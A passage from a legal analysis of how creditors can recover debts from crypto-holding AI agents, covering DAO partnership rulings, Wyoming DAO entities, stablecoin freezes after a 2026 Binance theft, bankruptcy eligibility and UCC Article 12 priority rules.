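In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument that Lido was autonomous software that nobody could sue. A company called Dolphin CL had appeared in court to make that argument. Judge Vince Chhabria pointed out that, on the facts alleged, Lido had a treasury, made decisions by vote and had hired more than 70 people. He added that even the investment firms in the case did not claim it was just software.

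The firms made a better argument based on the ordinary rules of partnership. Normally, a new partner needs the consent of all the others, and the partnership buys out a partner who leaves, but anyone can buy or sell LDO. The judge replied that partners can change these rules by agreement, even an implied one, and that the founders had plausibly made such an agreement by building Lido around tokens that anyone could trade.

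He then asked whether each firm had taken a meaningful part in running Lido.

- Paradigm bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total. Lido's website said it contributed research and code, and another investor wrote that it had guided Lido's development. It could be a partner.
- Andreessen Horowitz spent $70 million on tokens and announced that it would take part in governance. It could be a partner too.
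- Dragonfly was a closer call. It bought $25 million of tokens, used them to vote for Lido to sell it more, and said it looked forward to being more active. That was enough.
- Robot Ventures bought tokens in a group sale, and Lido called it a "strategic partner". Samuels did not allege that it had voted or said it would, so the judge dismissed it from the case.

Samuels was not a partner, because he had not helped to run the business. If buying a token had been enough to make him one, the firms could have argued that he shared the blame for his own loss.

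California gives new partners protection from a partnership's old liabilities. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, therefore overstates the risk when it warns that someone who buys tokens on the market and becomes a partner could face "potentially limitless exposure" to those liabilities. Chhabria noted that this protection might reduce what some of the firms owed and left the question for later. He ordered discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, to begin at once. He thought it might show that the partnership consisted of the founders alone, or that it included every token holder.

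Chhabria drew on a similar case, *Houghton v. Leshner*, about the lending protocol Compound. According to The Block's *Compound DAO sued by plaintiffs who held only $100 in COMP tokens* (2022), three people who held less than $100 of Compound's tokens filed the suit on 8 December 2022 against eight defendants, including the DAO. They too complained of unregistered securities. In the complaint, published by Rosen Law Firm (2022), they accuse the alleged partners of making, discussing and voting on governance proposals and of managing the response to a business crisis. They also accuse the founder, Robert Leshner, and another defendant of "shadow management" through the company Compound Labs.

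Judge Orrick, who had also heard the Ooki case, refused to dismiss the suit in September 2023. Blockworks' *Securities lawsuit against Compound founders, investors to proceed* reports that he found it plausible that Compound Labs and its associates had solicited the public to buy the tokens. He left the extent of each defendant's liability for summary judgment or trial. Serving a DAO was still not routine after Ooki. Court records on PacerMonitor show that a motion for alternative service on the DAO was still pending in October 2024, nearly two years after the suit began.

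### How much weight the rulings can bear

None of these rulings came after a trial. Sarcuni, Lido and Houghton were decisions on motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide only whether they would support a claim. For this reason, Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* cautions against hasty inferences from Sarcuni.

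The Ooki judgment is even weaker as precedent, because nobody on the defendant's side disputed the facts. The outside groups had warned that the DAO would not appear and that nobody would argue the merits. Orrick was unconvinced because the DAO knew about the case and could defend itself, but the DAO never appeared. He then declined to adopt the "Findings of Fact" that the CFTC had drafted.

A federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same district. Partnership is also a matter of state law, and California's appellate courts have the final say on it. The federal judges do not fully agree on who counts as a partner. Someone who bought 50 tokens and never voted would be a partner under Sarcuni but not on the theory that Chhabria accepted in Lido. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) points out that Chhabria relied chiefly on the argument that the investment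 firms had "meaningfully participated" in Lido's governance.

Getting past a motion to dismiss still helps a claimant. Discovery can produce the chat logs and wallet records that show who made decisions, and the prospect of owing the full amount gives a wealthy defendant a reason to settle. The definition of a partnership is also long settled, and only its application to tokens is new. A claimant should rely on that definition first, use the DAO rulings as examples of how judges have applied it, and check whether later decisions in the same cases have changed those rulings.

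What the founders say in public may matter as much as how they design the token. Burns quoted Kistner's remarks about regulators at length and plainly disliked them. A deployer who advertises an agent as beyond the reach of the law gives a court the same kind of evidence.

### A sole deployer, or a few friends

An agent can't be a partner, however much of the business it runs, because it is not a person. Someone who deploys an agent alone therefore has no partner. This matters little to the claimant, since the deployer usually owns the wallet and can be liable directly.

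The position changes if someone else joins in. A programmer who builds the agent for a fixed fee is not a partner, and neither is a lender who receives interest. California does not presume a partnership from wages, rent or loan repayments, even if they come out of profits. A programmer who takes 30 per cent of the profits and helps to decide what the agent sells runs a much greater risk of being treated as a partner. The three friends with the group chat are closer still to the DAO cases, and a claimant could argue that they are partners without relying on any ruling about tokens.

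### Holders of an agent's token

Many agents have a token that the public can buy. Xia and colleagues cite an estimate that blockchain-based AI agents had a combined market value of $8.6 billion in December 2024. Whether the buyers could be partners depends on what the token lets them do.

GOAT, the token that Truth Terminal promoted, gave its holders no vote over the bot's instructions and no share of its wallet. They were betting on the token's price, and nothing in Sarcuni or Lido suggests that doing so makes people partners. The holders might have claims against whoever sold them the token, but a supplier the bot had failed to pay could not collect from them.

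Suppose the holders of a token can vote on how an agent spends its money and receive part of the agent's earnings. All of them could owe the agent's debts under Sarcuni, but under the Lido approach only those with enough tokens to affect decisions and some record of taking part would be at risk. If the deployer kept 60 per cent of the tokens and a simple majority decides, the other holders can't change any result. A court following Lido might then find no partnership, and the claimant could sue only the deployer.

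Token holders probably take part in management even if they vote only on which AI model runs the business and leave everything else to the model. This case is harder because they could say that they manage nothing, but hiring and firing the manager is a large part of running any business. Lido's token holders did not check Ethereum transactions themselves either, and Chhabria described choosing who would do it as their most important vote.

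### An agent with no human participants

The argument that the defendant is only software failed in Lido, but it would be much stronger for an agent that nobody directs. Chhabria rejected it because the acts alleged were those of "an entity run by people". In the Ooki case, Orrick relied on the token holders' control of the keys. Neither reason would apply to an agent that created its only key in sealed hardware, if nobody votes, updates the code or receives the surplus.

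Two such agents trading together would not be a partnership or an unincorporated association, because each requires two or more persons and neither agent is a person. Orrick used fairness to recognise a group that already had members, but fairness can't create members where there are none. Treating the software itself as property might not help either, because a federal appeals court held in *Van Loon v. Treasury* (2024) that smart contracts nobody can change are not property under a sanctions law. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, and say that researchers still need to work out which threats are realistic.

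The claimant's best chance is then to sue the people who were involved earlier. If several people launched the agent as a joint business, those who have left remain liable for debts the partnership owed when they left. It is harder to hold them liable for debts the agent runs up years later. A negligence claim for releasing an agent they knew they could not stop does not depend on a partnership and may be better.

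Serving papers is also harder when there may be no humans involved. An automated reply in an agent's chat box acknowledging the lawsuit shows only that software processed a message. The forum post in Ooki was persuasive because it suggested that people connected with the DAO had read the papers. A claimant should therefore send the papers wherever a human might look, such as the project's forum, its code repository and its maintainers' social media accounts, and keep any replies. In 2022, courts in New York and England allowed claimants to serve unknown defendants by sending a token to a wallet, which is useful if a person watches the wallet.

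### Wyoming's two alternatives to partnership

DAO members can avoid being treated as partners by forming a recognised legal entity. JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* mentions Wyoming and Utah laws on classifying DAOs. Wyoming has the two best-known forms of entity.

Wyoming's first legal form for DAOs, which dates from 2021, is an adapted limited liability company. The company must register with the state, appoint an agent there to receive court papers, and publicly identify the smart contracts it uses. Its members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members. American CryptoFed, the first DAO to register, soon faced proceedings from the US securities regulator over its tokens. CityDAO, which also registered early, bought 40 acres in Wyoming.

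One person can form a DAO LLC, so a sole deployer could use one to hold an agent's wallet, as they could an ordinary company. An agent that nobody can alter would not qualify, because the law requires that the company's smart contracts can be updated. Under a 2022 amendment, the members manage the company, either alone or together with smart contracts.

The second form is the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, which became available in July 2024. It is a legal person separate from its members, who are again not liable merely for belonging to it. It needs at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose. It may run a profitable business but can't pay the profits out as dividends. It can pay members reasonable sums for work, including taking part in governance. Nouns DAO, which funds projects from auctions of digital art, adopted the form early. The token holders of Uniswap,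 one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges run by smart contracts, voted in September 2025 to form a DUNA and set aside about $16.5 million in tokens for past taxes and legal costs.

A DUNA could suit an agent with a large community of token holders who are willing to go without dividends. It doesn't suit the three friends, who are too few and want to split the takings. Neither form suits an agent with no humans, because both require members who are legal persons. A draft Delaware bill for AI-managed companies, discussed later with the other proposed forms, is meant to deal with agents more directly.

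Both forms should hold up in California, whose partnership law excludes associations formed under other kinds of statute. Registration gives a claimant a named defendant and, for a DAO LLC, an address for court papers, but it removes the chance of collecting from a wealthy member such as Paradigm. It does not cancel earlier debts. If the bZx DAO had become a DUNA the day after the theft, the people who were partners when the key leaked could still have owed the victims $55 million.

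## Freezing and recovering the funds

A judgment does not itself move any tokens. To get paid, the claimant still has to trace the money, find a person or firm that can freeze it or hand it over, and obtain, serve and enforce an urgent order. An agent can empty its wallet in seconds, so a claimant should start tracing long before winning the case.

The fullest recent evidence on these steps comes from a theft rather than an agent's unpaid debts. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance across ten blockchains. *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* (Malinga, 2026) reports that the analysis firm TRM Labs considers it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Binance could afford investigators and could reach the big stablecoin issuers directly, so a freelancer with an unpaid invoice should expect slower results.

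### Tracing the transfers

A tracer starts at the agent's address and follows each outgoing transfer until the tokens reach a company that checks its customers' identities, usually an exchange. The public trail ends there, because exchanges pool their customers' deposits. It can also break earlier, if someone moves the tokens to another blockchain or puts them through a mixer.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett describes how the mixer Tornado Cash works. A user deposits, say, 100 ether in a pool for deposits of that size and receives a password. Whoever has the password can later withdraw 100 ether to a different address. Anyone could match the withdrawal to the deposit if the pool had only one user, but this is much harder when it has thousands.

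Ordinary wallets cause a similar problem when they contain several people's money. Suppose the agent sends $60,000 of USDC to a wallet that already holds $40,000 of somebody else's money, and $50,000 then leaves for an exchange. The agent's share of that $50,000 is $10,000 if the oldest deposits leave first, or $30,000 if each deposit contributes in proportion. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), a fraud victim sued a Thai exchange, Bitkub, over stolen stablecoins. The English High Court accepted that the coins were property and that a claimant could trace them through a mixed wallet. But D'Aloia lost because his expert evidence did not prove that his coins had reached the exchange.

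An agent's unpaid supplier often doesn't have to trace the tokens. If the deployer owes the debt and owns the second wallet, the supplier can pursue whatever the deployer owns there. Tracing is necessary only for someone who claims to own those particular tokens, such as a theft victim.

Agents that copy themselves would make tracing harder. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that could earn enough to pay for their own computing and copies. If every copy keeps its own wallet, a claimant may have to pursue each wallet separately. If the copies share a wallet with the developer, or send their surplus to the developer, a claimant can trace the transfers to a person. Qu and colleagues expect developers to choose arrangements that pay the developer first, which would help claimants.

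### Finding someone who can act

An exchange or custodian can block a customer's account if the tokens are still in it. *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Ari Redbord of TRM Labs thinks further recovery depends on finding funds at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure them.

The company that hosts the agent can preserve logs and stop the program, but it cannot sign a transfer without the key. Asking the host to switch off the machine is risky for a claimant, because if the only copy of the key is in sealed hardware, a shutdown may destroy the key and leave no one able to move the tokens. It is safer to ask the host to preserve the server's contents first.

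For most agents, the stablecoin issuer is the most useful firm for freezing funds. The contract behind each of the main stablecoins includes a public list of blocked addresses. When the issuer adds an address, the contract rejects any transfer from it, even one with a valid signature. The agent keeps its key and its balance but can't spend the coins. EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026) reports that Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, blocked five addresses at the same moment on 9 November.

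Issuers can freeze stolen funds quickly. After the Binance theft, Tether blocked the stolen USDT within 37 minutes, and Circle froze $823 million of USDC shortly afterwards, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). Chowdhary's *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (2026) puts the amount Tether froze at more than $1.5 billion. A week after the theft, the analysis firm Elliptic estimated that issuers and others had frozen or seized about 44 per cent of the total, which it put at $6.43 billion. The recovery rate after the 2025 theft from Bybit, another exchange, was about 3 per cent. The Bybit thieves took mostly ether, which has no issuer to freeze it, so the difference is probably due as much to the type of asset stolen as to the speed of the response.

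Freezing funds quickly also leads to mistakes. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers. An agent that sells to anyone who pays could have its earnings frozen because one buyer paid with stolen coins.

The GENIUS Act will make this power compulsory in the United States once it takes effect. A company may issue payment stablecoins only if it has the technology to comply with lawful orders and does comply. American platforms may offer a foreign issuer's coins only if that issuer does the same. An order must be final, come from a court or federal agency under federal law, identify the coins or accounts with reasonable particularity, and be open to review or appeal.

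That definition helps prosecutors and sanctions officials more than the stranger with the damaged files, because the stranger's negligence claim arises under state law and a temporary order may not count as final. A state court can still use its ordinary powers against an issuer within its jurisdiction, but the Act may not add to those powers.

### Assets with no issuer

Nobody can block an address that holds bitcoin, or ether on Ethereum's main ledger. According to Basis Desk, a week after the Binance theft nobody had frozen any of the 18,270 stolen bitcoin or any of the stolen ether on that ledger.

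Some newer networks are easier to intervene in. Arbitrum, a "layer-2" network that processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum, has a 12-member Security Council with emergency powers. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) dates the council's intervention to 30 October, the day after the theft. With nine signatures, the council temporarily replaced the software that relays transactions into Arbitrum, then sent two transactions from the hackers' address without using their key. These moved 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens to a holding address.

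The haul was worth about $30 million at early November prices, or roughly 1 per cent of everything frozen. The power matters to agents' creditors because Base, which carries much of the agents' traffic, is also a layer-2 network. The tracking site L2BEAT found that 79 of 83 such networks give users no time to withdraw before a software change takes effect. A claimant should check who can change the network's software, though a council that acts after a multibillion-dollar theft may well not act over an unpaid bill of $8,000.

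### Are tokens property?

A court can preserve an asset, or order its sale, more easily if the law treats it as property. Yang (2025) explains in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* that English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property. A thing in possession is a physical object, such as a bicycle. A thing in action is a right that its holder can enforce only by suing, such as a debt. A bitcoin fits neither category, since nobody can pick it up and no one owes the holder anything.

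Judges had mostly worked around the problem before the UK's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* came into force on 2 December 2025. Under its one substantive section, a thing can be the object of property rights even if it fits neither category. The Act covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not Scotland.

The statute's cautious wording removes one objection without declaring that any particular token is property, so judges must still apply their existing tests. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, these include whether other people can identify the thing, whether its holder can transfer it, and whether someone can have exclusive control of it. Bitcoin and the main stablecoins should pass easily. If a court accepts that tokens are property, a claimant can seek injunctions and the tokens become available to creditors in an insolvency, but the ruling does not provide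 the private key needed to move them. American courts have reached much the same result without such a statute, and the federal government has been confiscating bitcoin for more than a decade.

### The urgent order

English courts grant two main kinds of injunction. A freezing order stops a defendant from disposing of assets up to a set value. The claimant must show a good arguable case and a real risk that the defendant will put the assets out of reach, and must usually promise to compensate the defendant if the order proves unjustified. A proprietary injunction protects particular assets that the claimant says belong to them. An unpaid supplier needs a freezing order, because selling computing power to an agent does not make the supplier the owner of the agent's tokens.

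American federal courts are less willing to freeze assets. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the Supreme Court held that they cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets before judgment merely to protect an ordinary claim for money. State law may help. California lets many business creditors attach property before judgment if they have a contract claim for a fixed or easily calculated sum. A stranger suing a Californian deployer for negligence generally can't do this, so the wallet may be empty before the case ends.

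A claimant who doesn't know the deployer's name can sue "persons unknown" in England, or a "John Doe" in the United States. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), hackers locked a Canadian insurance company's computers, and the company's insurer paid $950,000 in bitcoin to unlock them. Investigators traced 96 of the bitcoins to the exchange Bitfinex. The English judge accepted that bitcoin was property, granted a proprietary injunction and ordered the exchange to disclose what it knew about the account holder.

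A claimant who can't name the defendants must describe them clearly enough to show who is included, and must have some way of notifying them. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria* (2019), the UK Supreme Court refused to let an injured driver sue an unidentified motorist who had fled, because she could not serve him. "The persons who control this address" is a better description, since the claimant can send something to the address. But it describes no one if only a program controls the wallet. A freezing order is then useful only against exchanges, issuers and other firms that might help to move the money, because a judge can't punish software for contempt of court.

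### Serving the order

In *LCX AG v. 1.274M U.S. Dollar Coin* (2022), a New York court let an exchange use the blockchain to serve court papers on the hackers who had robbed it. The exchange's lawyers sent the hackers' wallet a token containing a link to the papers, and could record whether anyone clicked the link. The consortium that ran USDC at the time also blocked the coins under a court order.

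Binance has used the method on a much larger scale. Thompson (2026), in *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement*, describes notices in English, Korean and Chinese that Binance sent through Bitcoin transactions under orders from the Abu Dhabi Global Market Courts. The wallets held about 21,543 bitcoin, 85 per cent of it in 19 wallets. EconoTimes' *Binance Seeks Global Freeze Order for 23,444 Addresses Holding 21,543 Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) gives the number of addresses as 23,444. The notices make it harder for the holders, or an exchange that later receives the coins, to claim ignorance, but they do not stop anyone with a key from signing a transfer.

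Giving notice too early can also defeat a freeze, because the wallet's controller can move the funds first. Israel published a seizure notice in June 2023 for wallets linked to Tawfiq al-Law. According to US Senate Democratic staff, more than $34.6 million in USDT then left the wallets, and 34 of the 39 addresses remained unfrozen until March 2024 (EconoTimes, *Senate Democratic Staff Cite More Than $34.6 Million in USDT Outflows*, 2026). The chief executive of Tether, which issues USDT, defended the company's broader record. A claimant should ask the judge for an order without warning the controller, serve it on the issuer and the exchanges, and only then give the controller notice by sending a token to the wallet.

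### Turning a freeze into payment

A creditor gets nothing from frozen coins until someone hands over their value. Tether can destroy blocked coins and issue replacements to someone else, and Basis Desk reports that Tether had returned about $1.2 billion this way in earlier cases. Circle's contract for USDC, the coin agents mostly hold, has no such automatic function. The GENIUS Act may force Circle to change this, since issuers will have to be able to carry out lawful orders to seize or burn coins.

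Issuers may also refuse to return funds without a court's protection. Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026) explains that issuers and custodians wanted a formal legal basis before returning anything to Binance. Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions Frozen* (2026) reports that in November the Abu Dhabi court ordered 18 companies, including Circle, to keep the stolen tokens frozen. On 1 December a judge approved a six-week deadline for handing over the assets and allowed Binance to seek enforcement in Singapore, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). The first freezes took under an hour, but Binance may wait months for the recovered assets, which stay in a separate pool while the parties litigate over who owns them.

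If the deployer has the key, a court can order a transfer and fine or imprison a deployer who refuses. It can also appoint a receiver, an independent person who takes charge of property under the court's supervision. The receiver should move the tokens to a new address immediately, because the deployer or the agent may have kept a copy of the old key. A receiver can also collect what customers owe, sell volatile tokens with the court's permission, and distribute the proceeds to creditors. Delaying the sale can reduce what creditors receive. Bitcoin, for example, fell from about $76,000 to about $59,000 between early November and early December 2026.

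None of these measures work if the deployer truly cannot sign transactions. Courts don't normally imprison people for failing to do something they cannot do, but they can demand proof that the deployer cannot sign, such as the attestation and key records.

### Suing the wallet instead of its owner

Maritime law lets a creditor sue a ship without first finding its owner. An unpaid fuel supplier in an American port can ask a federal court to arrest the ship, and a marshal takes charge of it. The owner can free the ship by posting security. If nobody does, the court can sell it, pay claims from the proceeds and give the buyer a title free of the old debts.

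A firm that sells computing power to an agent is in much the same position as the ship's fuel supplier, because its customer may have no visible owner but does have something valuable. A similar arrest procedure for wallets would end the argument over whom to name as defendant, and might prompt a deployer who wanted the money back to come forward. However, a marshal can physically hold a ship in port, while payments from an arrested wallet would continue unless an issuer, a custodian or someone with the key carried out the order.

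Civil forfeiture comes closer to the digital case. The US government sues property that it links to a crime, and anyone who claims the property must prove an interest in it in court. In *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*, it sued coins taken from the online drug market Silk Road. The government gained control of the coins only because the hacker who held the key agreed to hand them over. Private creditors can't bring such cases, and an unpaid bill is not a crime, so legislators would have to create a new procedure for creditors.

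They would also have to decide where a wallet is. In *Ion Science v Persons Unknown* (2020), an English judge provisionally treated bitcoin as located where its owner is domiciled. A court can't apply that test to an agent whose owner nobody can find. A statute could instead use the location of the issuer, the custodian or the hosting company.

Qu and colleagues suggest attaching legal obligations to an agent's assets so that authorities could freeze or seize them, while keeping the people who enabled or profited from the agent liable. Freezing or seizing the assets would work if the agent keeps its savings in USDC but could fail if it converts them to bitcoin.

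### Code that nobody owns

The *Van Loon* ruling concerns software that nobody could control. In 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had laundered money through it. The listing included at least twenty smart contracts that nobody could alter. The developers had given up control of the pools in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Six users sued, and the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for them in November 2024.

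The sanctions statute lets the President block "property" in which a foreign national has an interest. Willett reasoned that something is property only if it can be owned, and that an owner can normally exclude other people. Nobody could stop anyone from using these contracts, so even the hackers could withdraw their money despite the sanctions.

The Treasury replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and that a user of this software had no second party to deal with. The lower court had compared the software to a vending machine, but a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. Willett also said that the code was not a service, which involves human effort, but a tool that people use to provide one. He acknowledged the dangers of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the statute, but thought Congress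 should deal with them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The ruling is narrower than people often assume. It interprets one group of sanctions laws and binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It does not protect contracts that someone can still change, or the people behind them. The judges also did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" or whether it had an interest in the contracts.

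Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury gives a deployer only weak support for arguing that tokens in a locked wallet are no longer property. Judge Willett wrote that ownership requires "some dominion", but the case was about Tornado Cash's code, not the ether that users had deposited. An issuer can still block stablecoins in such a wallet, but blocking a contract that many people share would freeze the other users' money too.

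The times below show what has happened in particular cases, and none of them is guaranteed.

| Kind of asset | Who can freeze it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens at an exchange or custodian | The company | Almost at once when it agrees to act, longer if it waits for a court order |
| USDT | Tether | 37 minutes after the Binance theft, but about nine months for most of the al-Law addresses |
| USDC | Circle | About an hour after the Binance theft |
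| Ether or other tokens on Arbitrum | Nine of the 12 Security Council members | One day after the Binance theft |
| Tokens in a contract with an administrator | Whoever holds the administrator's key, if the code allows a pause | As soon as enough keyholders sign |
| Bitcoin, or ether on Ethereum itself, in a private wallet | Nobody except the keyholder, by not spending it or by handing it over | No outside freeze, however long the claimant waits |
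| Ether in a contract that nobody can change | Nobody | No outside freeze |
| Stablecoins in a contract that nobody can change | The issuer, at the cost of freezing other users' coins | Potentially within an hour, if the issuer is willing |

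## Ranking the creditors

A freeze keeps the money in place but doesn't determine who gets it. If the agent's debts exceed its balance, someone has to rank the claims. Insolvency law ranks all the creditors' claims in a single proceeding, so a creditor should first ask whether one is possible. In the United States, an agent with no legal wrapper can't go bankrupt, but the people around it may be able to.

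### Who can go bankrupt

Under section 109 of the Bankruptcy Code, *Who may be a debtor*, only a municipality or a "person" with a home, a place of business or property in the United States can be a debtor. USLegal's *Person (Bankruptcy) Law and Legal Definition* quotes the Code's definition of "person", which includes individuals, partnerships and corporations. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* includes business trusts and unincorporated associations in the term "corporation".

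Software is none of these. The word "includes" leaves the list open, so a creditor could argue that software belongs on it. But the Code also has a wider term, "entity", which covers estates and all trusts, and Congress did not make every entity eligible for bankruptcy. Courts have generally refused bankruptcy to the estates of dead people for this reason, and a program has a weaker case than an estate.

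| What surrounds the wallet | Is US bankruptcy open? |
|---|---|
| One living deployer | Yes, for the deployer, whose other property and debts come in too |
| A deployer who has died | No, but a probate court can rank the estate's creditors |
| Two or more people in business together | Yes, for their partnership |
| A DAO or other association | Probably, as a partnership or a "corporation" |
| A company or business trust | Yes |
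| A trust that runs no business | No |
| Nobody | No |

An informal agreement can decide which of these rows applies. The notes to section 109 discuss a grocery store run by a married couple. If the couple agreed to be partners, even informally, the store is a separate entity, and its assets stay out of one spouse's chapter 13 repayment plan. If they only appeared to be partners, the assets can go to all of that spouse's creditors. Two friends who run an agent together could face the same dispute over whether the messages in which they set it up made them partners.

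Creditors can also force a deployer into bankruptcy, but if it has twelve or more creditors, three usually have to file together. Their claims can't be in genuine dispute, so a stranger who is still trying to prove negligence can't normally start the case. The stranger can take part once the case has begun, because the Code's definition of "claim" includes disputed claims and claims of uncertain amount. If a DAO is a partnership, a single partner can start a case against it, which helps when thousands of token holders would never agree on a petition.

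If bankruptcy is unavailable, a court may still appoint a receiver. However, a receivership does not automatically stop creditors nationwide from collecting, and it lacks most of bankruptcy's powers to recover earlier payments.

### What a race costs

Without a collective proceeding, creditors race to collect before the money runs out. Suppose a wallet has $200,000 left and five suppliers are each owed $150,000. In a collective proceeding, each would receive $40,000, less a share of the costs. In a race, each might spend $20,000 on lawyers and tracing, for a total of $100,000. The fastest would collect $150,000, the next $50,000 and the other three nothing.

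Creditors also start racing to collect too early. A supplier who hears that the agent has missed one payment does best to seize the wallet that day, even if the agent would have paid everyone by the end of the month. The stranger with the damaged files is usually the slowest to collect, since a supplier can sue on an invoice while the stranger still has to prove fault. Bankruptcy reduces the advantage of collecting first by letting the officer recover many payments made in the 90 days before the case, or in the year before it if the payment went to an insider such as a company's owner.

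### Why control beats a filed notice

Lenders try to avoid the race by taking security when they make the loan. The lender must "perfect" that security to make it effective against most other creditors. The rules are in the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that states enact with small changes. Lenders traditionally perfect an interest in intangible property by filing a notice in a public registry under the borrower's name. A creditor who obtains a court lien before the lender files or perfects can rank ahead of the lender under section 9-317 (Counsel Stack, *Interests That Take Priority over or Take Free of Security Interest*).

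Until recently, filing was the only way to perfect a security interest in cryptocurrency held directly. Croke Fairchild's *Control Is the New Possession* (2026) describes how lenders also used custody agreements, negotiated priorities and heavily qualified legal opinions, which worked but were expensive. Amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code drafted in 2022 created Article 12, which covers "controllable electronic records". IICLE's *Corporate and Commercial Flashpoints June 2025* (2025) explains that such a record must have some use that one person can enjoy and deny to everyone else, such as spending a bitcoin. New York's version took effect on 3 June 2026.

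Article 12 treats control of a token much like possession of a watch. To have control under Section 12-105, in the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record*, a person must be able to enjoy substantially all the token's benefit, prevent others from doing so, and transfer control to someone else. The last two powers must be exclusive, though the law presumes that they are. The person must also be able to show that they have these powers, and a cryptographic key is enough to do so.

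Under section 9-326A, *Priority of Security Interest in Controllable Account, Controllable Electronic Record* (New York State Senate), a lender with control ranks ahead of a lender without it, regardless of who lent first.

Suppose a deployer borrows $200,000 from lender A, which files a notice in July. In September the deployer borrows $300,000 from lender B and moves the agent's $400,000 of tokens to an address only B can spend from. When the deployer defaults, B takes $300,000 and A takes the remaining $100,000. The agent's suppliers and anyone it has injured get nothing from the wallet.

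If B had perfected only by filing, and had filed after A, each lender would have received $200,000. If neither lender had perfected and the deployer had gone bankrupt, the bankruptcy officer could have set aside both security interests. If the deployer also had $750,000 of other debts and no other property, every creditor would then have received 32 cents on the dollar.

The argument for ranking B first is that B has stopped the borrower from spending the tokens, which A's filed notice doesn't do. The drawback is that a supplier who searches the registry in October will find A's loan but not B's, and the ledger won't show B's either. A supplier offering credit should therefore ask who else has power over the keys.

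Control also helps a lender who doesn't know the deployer's name. The borrower's location determines which state's law governs a filing, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 9-306B*, and the registry lists borrowers by name. For control, Article 12 instead applies the law of the jurisdiction that the token or its system specifies, or of the District of Columbia if neither specifies one.

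Older loans have some protection. The Maine Legislature's *Digital Assets in Commerce*, which reprints the amendments with their official comments, describes a grace period that ends on 1 July 2025 or a year after the state's law takes effect, whichever is later. If New York follows that timetable, a lender who ranked first before June 2026 has until June 2027 to take control.

### Sharing the keys with an agent

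Moving all the tokens to B's address protects B but leaves the agent with nothing to spend. To keep working, the agent needs to share control of the tokens with B, and the official comments explain when sharing is allowed.

Suppose the wallet needs signatures from both the borrower and the lender. The lender doesn't have control, because the borrower can block any transfer. If the wallet instead needs any two of three signatures, and an independent custodian has the third key, the lender does have control, because the lender and the custodian can act without the borrower.

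If the agent holds that third key, whether the lender has control depends on whether software counts as a "person". The UCC's definition, in the New York State Senate's *General Definitions*, is broader than the Bankruptcy Code's and ends with "any other legal or commercial entity". The better reading is that this phrase covers organisations the law already recognises, like the companies, trusts and associations listed before it, although someone could argue that an agent with customers and income is a commercial entity.

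If the agent is not a person, its key counts as the deployer's. The deployer then has two of the three keys and can spend without the lender, while the lender can do nothing without the deployer, so the lender lacks control. In the $400,000 example, B would collect $200,000 instead of $300,000, assuming it had also filed a notice after A. B can avoid this by replacing the agent's key with a custodian's, or by having a custodian hold the tokens and acknowledge that it holds them for B. An acknowledgment from the agent wouldn't work, because it would count as the borrower's own, which the comments rule out.

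B might instead take a full copy of the private key and leave the agent with the original. In one of the comments' examples, two people can each act alone, and both have control. B would therefore seem to rank ahead of A, but the agent could still empty the wallet, so B also needs a spending limit that the wallet's code enforces.

Under section 12-105, a person can have control of a token even if the system restricts how people use it or transfers it automatically, because the person's power over it can still be exclusive. An issuer's ability to block a stablecoin address is probably a restriction of this kind, though the comments do not cover it.

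If the only key is in sealed hardware and nobody can direct the program, nobody has control. Under the comments, a person who has the key but lacks the device needed to use it still has control, but this deployer never had the key. A lender could still file a notice against a known deployer and gain priority in the tokens, but nobody could reach them without an issuer's help.

### Buyers who acted in good faith

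A business that accepts an agent's tokens needs to know that a lender or a theft victim won't demand them back. Article 12 protects a "qualifying purchaser", which Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 12-102* defines as someone who obtains control of the token for value, in good faith and without notice of anyone else's property claim to it. Under the New York State Senate's *Rights in Controllable Account, Controllable Electronic Record, and Controllable Payment Intangible*, such a buyer takes the token free of those claims, and a public filing doesn't count as notice of them. The buyer can take priority even over an earlier, perfected security interest, according to the text published by the New Hampshire General Court.

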